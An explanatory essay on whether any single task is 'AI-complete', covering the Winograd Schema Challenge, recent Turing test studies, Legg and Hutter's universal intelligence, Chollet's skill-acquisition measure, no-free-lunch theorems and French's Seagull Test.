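The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011, partly because he thought the Turing test was too easy to game. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. If we replace "large" with "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that ignores the changed word, for example by always picking the most recently mentioned noun, would be right only half the time.

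In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, several of whom helped create the challenge, recall why it seemed to need common sense. The schemas draw on knowledge of containers, lines of sight, gratitude and odd behaviour at parties, and the researchers expected that a system able to reason with this knowledge would know much more and could keep acquiring it.

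For years the Winograd Schema Challenge looked as hard as its designers had hoped. At the only formal contest, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. On the schemas themselves, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance appeared in 2018, scoring 57.1%. A system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and by November RoBERTa had reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people. RoBERTa was a language model trained on a very large body of text to fill in missing words. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar sentences written by paid members of the public.

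The fine-tuned model chose between two nouns. Kocijan and colleagues report that models that chose correctly often couldn't explain their choice correctly, or even pick the right explanation from a list. They conclude that it was wrong to assume that solving the schemas would require common sense, or that a system that solved them could behave intelligently in general. Their wider criticisms of language models are now four years old and are little help in judging current systems, but their conclusion about 2019 doesn't depend on those criticisms.

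In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis predicting that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without advancing language understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the problem, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

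### The Turing test

Turing's test looked like the best candidate for an AI-complete problem. The judge may ask about anything, so it seemed that a machine would have to be competent at almost every human activity to pass.

The strongest study so far is Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), which they first released in 2025 and later extended with a longer version of the experiment. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. This is harder for the machine than a one-to-one chat because the judge can compare it directly with a real human. In this format, judges had correctly identified earlier models as machines more than 90% of the time.

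The main experiments used 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for research studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, and the 1,023 that counted had a median of eight messages.

The instructions given to the models made a large difference. The basic prompt told a model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it useful facts such as recent news. The "persona" prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges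 chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

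Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people it competed with. The 15-minute experiment had 205 participants and 396 games, with nearly three times as many messages per game as the shorter experiment. It used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges still couldn't reliably tell the persona-prompted models from people, so the short time limit doesn't explain the earlier result.

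But with the basic prompt, judges chose GPT-4.5 in only 36% of games, which was not significantly better than ELIZA's score. Adding a few lines about slang and shyness to the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score. GPT-4.5 knows and can do vastly more than ELIZA, and its abilities are the same with either prompt, so the test can't mainly measure the breadth of competence that made people think it was AI-complete.

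Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, which supports the same conclusion. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable grounds for a correct verdict. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. This is the same gap as in Yampolskiy's proof, since an introverted 19-year-old can fail to answer a question about algebraic geometry and still seem human.

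Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the test in Finnish. They expected the model to do worse because it had presumably seen much less Finnish text. They used ChatGPT 5.2 and had it write its own persona prompt, to reduce their influence on its performance. The 36 participants each acted as both judge and witness, with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

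This study is much weaker evidence than the American one. It counts any result that doesn't differ significantly from chance as a pass, and such a result is easy to get with 36 games. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the result is compatible with judges who can identify the human two times out of three. The study also didn't include a weak opponent like ELIZA to test whether these judges could recognize any machine.

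In 23 of the 178 question-by-question assessments, the Finnish judges gave colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They were right in two of those and wrong in 15. Jones and Bergen argue that a model may fail for superficial reasons but can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than an actual person. The Finnish data suggest that such a trick can be very effective when judges hold outdated beliefs about what AI can write. But it doesn't explain all the judges' errors, because in the other 155 assessments they were right 64 times and wrong 55 times, still not much better than guessing.

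Results also vary with the subject. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model knew the facts and the slang but was unconvincing on fear and the discipline of training. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) describe the difference between people and AI as shrinking, based on 72,191 short tests on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and colour estimation.

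### How a program can reach a human score without solving the problem

Most arguments for AI-completeness were that people use broad knowledge to do the task, so a machine will need broad knowledge too. Kocijan and colleagues identify this inference as a mistake. A machine may do the task in another way, and there are at least three reasons a test might not reveal this.

The first is that tests sample typical cases, whereas a reduction may need the hardest ones. In the sentence "Ann bet Bella that 391 was a prime number, and when they checked, she had to pay," "she" is Ann, because 391 is 17 × 23. If we change 391 to 397, which is prime, "she" is Bella. We could replace the claim about 391 with any other claim that is true or false, so every yes-or-no question reduces to working out a pronoun. A program that could handle *every* such sentence would have to know whether each mathematical conjecture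 is true and which side will win next year's election.

So in one sense, resolving pronouns is as hard as any other problem in AI. But the Winograd test contains no sentences like this, because Levesque wanted ones that people understand without noticing any ambiguity. When other researchers proposed turning brainteasers into schemas, Kocijan and colleagues replied that they couldn't see the point. They are right if the goal is to test common sense. But the strange sentences are the ones that would make the problem AI-complete, and a program can get 90% on the natural ones without being able to resolve any of the strange ones. Similarly, translating news rarely requires the skills needed to translate a difficult poem.

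The second reason is that regularities in the data can stand in for understanding. In one Winograd problem, Joe has sold his house and bought another nearby, and the question is which house "it" refers to in "He will be moving out of it on Thursday." A program can get this right without understanding house moves, because people write about moving out of old houses far more often than new ones. In 2021 Google reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". One group of researchers found that 37 of the 273 standard sentences could be solved from simple associations of this kind. That is under 14% of the test, so it can't explain a score of 90%, but these are only the associations that people noticed. A language model trained on billions of words has many others available.

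Rewording the test gives a better idea of how much such patterns matter. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased sentences from WinoGrande without changing the problems, and every model tested did worse in every category of common sense. Memorisation of the test sentences did not fully explain the drop. A change of wording should barely affect a system that relies entirely on knowledge of trophies and suitcases, so these models were relying at least partly on the wording.

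Finally, the task in the test may be easier than the open task it represents. Winograd questions name two candidates, one of which is always right. In ordinary language, the thing a pronoun refers to may not be mentioned at all, as with "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home." Levesque and his collaborators considered also asking for explanations, but had no clear way to grade them. Restrictions that make a test easy to score, such as ImageNet's fixed list of labels and the Turing test's five minutes of chat, tend to remove the open-ended part of the problem.

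### What could we build from perfect solvers?

A *complete* solution to one of these problems might still give us the rest. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, tests that idea in *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of notes on his website Cognitive Medium. He asks us to imagine that, a few decades from now, programmers can call a perfect classifier or a perfect image generator as easily as they now call a sorting routine. He then asks which problems that are impossible today would become possible.

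He finds surprisingly few, and says he is disappointed by his own answers. A perfect image classifier doesn't obviously give us segmentation, which means marking out each object in a picture. Perfect segmentation of still pictures doesn't give us segmentation of video, because when one person walks behind another, the system has to recognize who comes out on the other side.

Nielsen is slightly too pessimistic about the first step. We could cut a photograph into thousands of overlapping pieces and run the classifier on each one, which would give a rough box around each dog. This reduces locating objects to classifying them, and engineers used it in practice. However, it doesn't help with the person who disappears from view.

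Nielsen's more interesting case is a hypothetical system that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. Even if we grant that it must understand the mathematics to do so, we can't ask it a question, and it can't prove a theorem or come up with a new definition. It can only translate text, and has no way to apply its understanding to anything else. Nielsen concludes that no narrowly defined problem can be AI-complete.

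He hasn't proved this, since a clever reduction might exist that nobody has thought of. The Ann and Bella example shows one that is easy to miss. It could even be adapted to translation. If the target language required a different word in "she had to pay" for an older and a younger woman, the translator would have to settle the bet. But this works only if "perfect translation" includes correctly translating sentences that depend on unsolved mathematics, which no human translator can do and no customer expects. We lack reductions for problems as people normally define them, and defining a problem broadly enough for the reductions to work more or less puts the whole of AI into the definition.

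### Did the problems share a common core?

The people who called these problems AI-complete may have been right that they shared a common core, and wrong only about how soon someone would reach it. By the middle of the 2020s a single chatbot could translate, resolve pronouns, describe photographs and pass for a person in conversation. If the problems were unrelated, it would be a strange coincidence for one kind of system to become good at all of them within a few years.

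Some of the evidence supports this. *Beyond rating scales* reports that by September 2022, 20 models had scored above the human baseline on standard collections of language tasks, which include judging grammar, answering questions and reasoning about causes. But the human baseline came from non-experts, and developers could fine-tune a model on each task separately. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a better example. It had learned only to predict the next word of a text, yet it got about 88% of Winograd schemas right without special training on them, although some of the test sentences had appeared in its training data. It could also translate. The best-known criticism of the Winograd results concerned models fine-tuned for the task, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover systems like GPT-3.

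Language models also avoid Nielsen's objection about the mathematics translator. We can get a translation by writing the sentence, adding a request for the French, and letting the model continue the text. We can get a proof by writing the theorem and asking for a proof. Writing the prompt takes little work and turns an instance of one problem into an instance of text prediction, so it is a reduction in the ordinary sense, though it works only as well as the model does.

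However, text prediction is a broad problem. The text these models learn from contains translations, arguments, proofs and conversations, so a good predictor has to be fairly good at all of them. GPT-3 shows that ability on a very broad problem carries over to narrower ones. AI-completeness requires the opposite, that a solution to one narrow problem carries over to everything else, and the first systems to solve these problems are strong evidence against that. Single-purpose networks were the first to solve three of the five problems (object recognition, CAPTCHAs and news translation), and those networks couldn't do the other tasks on the list.

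The method did carry over. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind RoBERTa and GPT-3, in 2017 and first tested it on translation. Their translation program couldn't hold a conversation, but other people later trained the same design on different text to do so. Progress on one problem therefore helped a great deal with the others, but researchers still had to gather new data and train a new system each time, which a reduction would have made unnecessary.

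The common-core reading therefore seems about right for language tasks, as a claim about what one learning method can learn from enough varied text. The Turing test results support it less than one might expect, because the persona prompt changed the score so much without changing what the model could do. If the core were all that mattered, models should also do about equally well on any two tasks that need the same knowledge, but every model did worse on the paraphrased WinoGrande sentences than on the originals, which need the same knowledge.

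## Defining the threshold by generality

One can also define AI-completeness without using people as the standard. A problem is then AI-complete if solving it requires a general problem-solver or readily yields one. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, similarly calls a problem AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating AGI. The entry adds that people usually frame such problems in terms of human-level intelligence, although there may be many problems that AI can solve and people can't. If so, human performance is a rather arbitrary threshold.

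A task can require general intelligence without readily yielding it, and Nielsen's perfect translator of mathematics books might be an example. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that most tasks don't even require general intelligence, because a machine can acquire a skill such as chess without the general ability to learn that people use. He concludes that a machine's skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

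This suggests that, on the generality reading, AI-complete problems are those like "learn whatever task the examiner sets tomorrow". Such problems require the ability to learn, which Yampolskiy's definitions left out. But one still has to specify which tasks the examiner may set, and how quickly and how well the machine must learn them. The three accounts of generality below differ on these points.

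### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a definition of intelligence meant to apply to any machine, however unlike a person. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and formalizes each part of that idea mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told its goal and has to work out from the rewards what earns them, like an animal that a trainer feeds for doing a trick. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward when it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

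The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. It includes games of chance, as long as a computer could calculate the probabilities.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ.
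- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

E is infinite, so its environments can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer, and the weights likewise favour agents that expect simple patterns.

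Suppose, as a toy example, that only three environments exist. In the first, the agent earns rewards by pressing the left button every time. In the second, it has to press a different button from the one it pressed last. The third is chess. If their shortest descriptions are 2, 3 and 10 bits long (real ones would be much longer), their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. The agents in the table resemble ones that Legg and Hutter discuss, but the rewards are made up. The simple learner repeats whichever action has earned the best rewards so far. The learner with memory also takes its previous actions into account, so it can discover that alternating earns rewards.

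| Agent | Left button | Alternating | Chess | Universal intelligence | The same, with chess built into the reference machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Learner with memory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.001 |

The learner with memory scores 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.338, out of a possible 0.376. The chess program performs perfectly in the most complex of the three environments but scores almost nothing, because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern in the other two.

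A theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer could run, gets the highest score over the full set of environments. At each step AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

People have no special place in this definition. Legg and Hutter suspect that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They say this is difficult to know without experiments.

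One objection is that nobody can calculate Υ. Finding an environment's complexity requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without any general way to tell that they will. Legg and Hutter reply that Υ is a definition, not a test. They compare it with defining a random sequence as one that has no pattern of any kind, which makes sense even though nobody can check for every pattern. In practice, one could generate programs at random, use them as environments, and measure the agent's reward. Legg and Veness (2011) later proposed a way to estimate Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter's reply works for defining intelligence, but it is less helpful for setting a threshold, because an estimate from a sample of environments can't establish that a system has passed an exact value of Υ.

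### The choice of reference machine

The dependence on a reference machine is a more serious problem. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight. In the last column of the table, the reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so chess takes one bit to describe and the two button games take 10 and 11. No complexity has changed by more than nine bits, but nine bits changes a weight by a factor of 512, and the chess program has moved from last place to first.

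Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can change the ranking almost without limit. For example, in one possible environment, the agent's first action determines whether it receives full reward forever or none. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. On that machine, any agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, whatever it does afterwards, and every other agent scores below 0.001. They show that for every agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. AIXI has the highest possible score on its own machine but can score close to the minimum on another.

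A bad choice of machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. Suppose the machine gives a large weight to an environment that gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from a certain routine. AIXI will then keep to the routine as long as it expects even a little reward from it. It never learns that departing would have been safe, because trying it looks too dangerous.

Hutter co-wrote both papers, and the later one concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to a reference machine. A fair objection is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already suggested using only simple reference machines, and they expected that switching between them would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to favour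 machines that others can easily imitate, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. They also consider requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that objection is right, even an agreed reference machine would not justify the weights.

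Leike and Hutter also prove that in their version of the measure, which discounts later rewards, a lookup table can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The table lists what AIXI would do after every possible history of the first k steps, with k large enough that the remaining rewards are negligible. If the environment can send four different signals at each step, a table for 100 steps needs about 10<sup>60</sup> entries. Each entry depends on everything that has happened so far, so the table behaves exactly like an excellent learner until it runs out, after which it can't learn anything. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can go on learning, just as the giant table of conversations could match a person for a while without being general. Legg and Hutter would not count this against the measure, since they think only an agent's performance matters, not how it works inside.

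### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Chollet, by contrast, thinks performance alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it by supplying more data. His example is a program that stores a good response to each of a very large number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited data, such a program can play any video game well, but learning one game leaves it no better prepared for the next.

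He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes three things into account: what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much relevant experience it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. He calls the last of these generalization difficulty:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

H is Kolmogorov complexity, written K above. Sol is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice situations. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns TrainSol into Sol. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and the conversion takes 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.1, so a solution to the practice situations was nearly enough for the test. A 500-bit conversion would make the difficulty 0.5.

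In simplified form, the score for one task is the generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose that two programs learn a new card game and both then win 70% of their test games, so they are equally skilled. Program A started with 0.5 units of relevant knowledge and got 1.5 from practice. Program B started with 0.1 units and got 0.4 from practice. If the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both, A scores 0.5/2 = 0.25 and B scores 0.5/0.5 = 1, which makes B four times as intelligent on this task. Suppose instead that A's practice had covered nearly every situation in the test, so that the difficulty for A was only 0.1. A's score would fall to 0.05, making B 20 times as intelligent, although both programs would still win 70% of their games.

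The full definition averages such scores over many tasks and gives each task a subjective value. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC as a practical substitute.

The definitions also disagree about efficiency. Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence shouldn't include the resources a system uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. An agent that learns quickly from data does score somewhat higher on their measure, because a slower learner misses rewards in the meantime, but the amount of computation an agent uses doesn't affect its score.

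Chollet's account separates the range of tasks a system can learn from how efficiently it learns them. The two needn't go together, since the imaginary apprentice that can learn any trade, but very slowly, has a wide range and low efficiency. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) conflates them, reasoning that a more intelligent system in Chollet's sense can acquire a broader range of skills and so is more general. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, is more cautious. It treats efficiency at acquiring skills as clearly one sign of intelligence, but probably not all that people mean by the word.

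On either component, generality comes in degrees. Chollet says explicitly that general intelligence is not something a system either has or lacks.

### Is generality all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, thinks that it is. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he argues that a system is either generally intelligent or not, with nothing in between. His main analogy is Turing-completeness. A set of rules is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Very simple rules can meet this condition, and rules that fall just short can't do the same by trying harder. His second analogy is probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements leave only one correct way to reason about uncertainty. So some abilities are all-or-nothing, and some have only one form. He then argues that general intelligence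 is like this:

1. People can think about any mathematical object. When something has too many parts to hold in mind, they treat groups of parts as new objects, as when a mass of traders becomes "the market". The new objects follow different rules from their parts, but people can learn those rules too.
2. Everything in the world can be described mathematically, so people are able in principle to understand any system. They may run out of working memory, but that is a quantitative limit, and pen and paper help.
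3. Any agent has to deal with a world too large to fit in its head, so it needs abstractions of this kind. It can't know in advance what the next one will be like, since biology is nothing like particle physics. It therefore has to be able to model anything.
4. A system that can do this is general in the same sense as people are, and one that can't is fundamentally more limited.

Ruthenis allows that a system may become general before it becomes powerful. Its general reasoning might have little computing power, be used rarely, or be overridden by habits, so the system may have to "grow" into its intelligence. He points out that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size.

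One reply is that universality is binary, but nothing sudden has to happen when a system acquires it. A child can either reach a certain shelf or not, but she becomes able to reach it by growing fractions of a millimetre at a time. In the same way, what an AI system learns might gradually become broader and more complex until the system can model anything. Other abilities that Ruthenis associates with general intelligence, such as adapting quickly and staying aimed at a goal, also seem to be matters of degree. This reply shows only that a binary property is not enough to establish a jump. It doesn't prove that capability will grow smoothly, and whether generality brings fast growth is a separate question.

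Ruthenis concedes that a weak general system would look, from the outside, much like a capable system that isn't general. If so, the threshold is also hard to use because crossing it would make little immediate difference to what a system can do, and tests of its behaviour would not reveal that it had crossed.

The claim that people can understand anything is also open to doubt. Nobody has found a process that people are unable to model, but this is weak evidence for the claim, because people might well mistake such a process for random noise.

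### What "in principle" leaves out

The analogy with Turing-completeness has the same weakness as Hassabis and Musk's claim that the brain is general in the way a computer is. Knowing that a system can in principle represent any problem helps very little in estimating the time, memory or data it would need to solve one.

Turing-completeness assumes unlimited memory, so the sharp distinction Ruthenis relies on applies to idealised machines. Real machines differ only in ways he sets aside as quantitative. Those differences can still determine whether a task gets done. For example, a person may be unable to multiply long numbers without pencil and paper.

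Time matters just as much. With enough paper, a person could in principle work through a large language model's calculations by hand and so do everything the model can. But if producing one word takes a trillion arithmetic operations and the person does one per second, the first word will take about 32,000 years, far longer than anyone lives.

The need for data is the most important omission. Turing-completeness concerns which programs a machine can run, but a learner also has to find the right one. Suppose that whether a machine part fails depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about it, which gives 2²⁰ possible combinations, a little over a million. Suppose also that a learner can represent every possible rule for predicting failures and has no preference among them. After seeing a million combinations, it still can't predict the next new one, because half of the rules that fit its data predict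 failure and half don't. To avoid having to see every combination, it needs to favour some rules over others, and the ability to represent every rule doesn't provide that preference.

Ruthenis partly answers this. He thinks the world is full of regularities that make compact models possible, and he describes general intelligence as something that quickly finds good guidelines in a new environment without much trial and error. But this describes how efficiently a system learns, as Chollet's definition does, and efficiency comes in degrees. Generality may be binary if it means the ability to represent anything, but we can infer little from that ability about what a system can achieve. The ability to learn anything quickly is much more informative, but the analogy with Turing-completeness doesn't support the claim that this ability is binary.

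### General over which problems?

The machine parts example is a special case of the no-free-lunch theorems. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) summarises them as showing that all algorithms perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. This applies both to learning from examples and to searching for the best option.

In the version for search, as stated in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), any two search methods that never try the same point twice do equally well when averaged over all possible functions. For example, if you are looking for the highest point in a landscape, always walking downhill works as well as always walking uphill, averaged over all mathematically possible landscapes. This is because in nearly all of them, the height of one spot is unrelated to the height of the next, so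 going uphill doesn't help you find the peak.

Some people take this to mean that general intelligence is impossible. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a version of this objection, in which the theorems seem to rule out intelligence if it means doing better than average on unknown problems. It answers that intelligence can only work in worlds with regularities, because a completely random world would have nothing to learn. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* also stresses that the theorems are not a recommendation to treat all problems as equally likely.

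*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that all search methods perform equally on a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". A set is closed under permutation if you can take any function in it, shuffle which input gets which value, and always get another function in the set. Real landscapes fail this condition, because cutting a map into tiny squares and shuffling them produces a map that doesn't look like any real landscape. Igel and Toussaint report that only a negligible fraction of possible sets meet the condition, and that the problems people face in practice probably don't.

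So the theorems allow one method to be much better than another on the problems that matter, but only because it suits those problems. Chollet applies this to people. Shown a few dots on a page, people are very good at finding a short route that visits them all, and the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the number of dots. Asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited dot. People are also excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. He compares human intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, a far wider range of activities than human bodies evolved for, but could not live on the surface of Venus.

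Universal intelligence avoids the theorems' conclusion by giving simple environments more weight. This weighting allows one agent to be better than another overall, but it also makes the choice of reference machine matter so much. Any account of generality has to favour some problems over others, and no mathematical result determines which.

A definition of AI-completeness by generality therefore has to specify a range of problems, roughly how much each one matters, a required level of performance, and limits on time, memory and data. A problem is then AI-complete for that range if a procedure that takes little computation can turn a solver for it into a system that reaches the required level across the range within those limits. As with Yampolskiy's definitions, the procedure must be too weak to solve the problems by itself. Whether predicting text is AI-complete would then depend on the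 range. It is a plausible candidate if the range is problems that people can pose and answer in writing, but much less plausible if the range includes controlling an unfamiliar machine.

### How people re-enter the scale

In June 2026 a group at Google DeepMind that included both Legg and Hutter used universal intelligence as the background for a discussion of superintelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat intelligence as a continuum with AIXI, the theoretical maximum, at the far end. Because it is a continuum, they see no need for exact thresholds, and they don't use the score literally. But they still need to say roughly where AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) lie, and for this they use people:

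- An AGI performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already exceed people in many respects, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.
- An ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. For example, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and take perhaps a tenth of the time.
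- A system that matched human experts across the board, but did not exceed them, would fall somewhere in between.

The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues recognise that people become more capable as their tools improve, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. Without a limit on tools, people could match any ASI by first building one of their own. Fixing a date solves the problem that Yampolskiy's human oracle had with hieroglyphs, where the class of AI problems changed whenever people learned something new. Genewein and colleagues also consider defining ASI as a system so capable that adding a large group of people would not improve its results. They reject this definition partly because it could raise the threshold much higher, and partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete, when it would still take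 people to get useful results from the system.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the measure to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, so they also suggest a softer version that uses probabilities.

Something has to determine the range, and human interests are a reasonable choice. Using human performance to mark points on the scale is more doubtful, because nobody knows where a person would fall on it. The simplest environments make up almost all of the Legg–Hutter score. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10<sup>−301</sup>, and a program that simulated an ordinary office would probably be far longer. "Median human" and "high on the continuum" could therefore be different thresholds. A system could score higher than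 any person and still be unable to do most office jobs, and a system that did those jobs as well as the median person might score low if it could not learn simple games unlike anything in its training.

Chollet openly accepts the human standard. He argues that measuring intelligence requires a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to people are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. Goldfeder and colleagues see no reason to treat human performance as the natural reference point. They would measure how quickly and efficiently a system adapts to important tasks, including tasks outside the human domain. Their proposal still relies on human judgement to decide which tasks are important, but it shows that people can choose the tasks without using human scores as the standard. For example, a threshold could require a system to learn to operate any machine in a particular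 factory within a day, which could be tested without knowing how long a person would take.

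## Why tests calibrated on people misjudge machines

A person's test score is useful because we already know much of what else people can do. A student who passes a medical exam can also remember yesterday, find her way home and notice when a question is a joke. Examiners don't test these abilities because every candidate has them. A machine might pass the exam and have none of them, in which case its score overstates how general it is. Tests can also understate a machine's generality. If people do well on a test because they have hands or grew up in a certain country, a general system without those advantages will do badly.

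### Tests that reward being human

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) tells a parable about how a test can understate a machine's abilities. On a Nordic island, seagulls are the only animals that fly. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flying, so they decide to say that a machine flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Their Seagull Test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats, albatrosses and perhaps even seagulls from other islands. French thinks the Turing test has the same fault, because a very intelligent machine would fail it by not answering as a human would.

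His evidence is a kind of question he calls subcognitive, because the answer depends on associations people aren't aware of. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". A judge could measure such reaction times in a group of people the day before a Turing test, then see which candidate comes closer to the average. She could also ask for ratings out of ten for "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Flugblogs sounds awful and Flugly rather sweet, because each reminds us of other words without our noticing.

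French argues that banning these questions wouldn't help, because ordinary questions depend on the same associations. Even the body affects those associations. Someone just like us but with eyes on her knees would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways differently, and a patient judge could detect the difference, even though nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence.

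French also predicted that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass the Turing test. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he said it would have to be a "carbon copy" of a person, physically, socially and behaviourally. Turney replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) with a simple program that had no body and answered questions like French's using statistics from a large collection of text. Language models, which learn from far more text, have since passed Turing tests. The judges in those tests mostly made small talk and hadn't polled anyone beforehand, so the tests were easier than French's. Even so, the results leave little reason to think that a machine needs to have lived a human life to pass.

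French's main point doesn't depend on the prediction. A helicopter can fly, but it would fail the Seagull Test even if engineers built good imitation seagulls, so we learn little about a machine's generality from its failure. French accepted that a machine that passed the Turing Test would be intelligent. That is harder to accept for the short tests people actually run, because adding a few lines about slang and shyness to a model's prompt has doubled its score.

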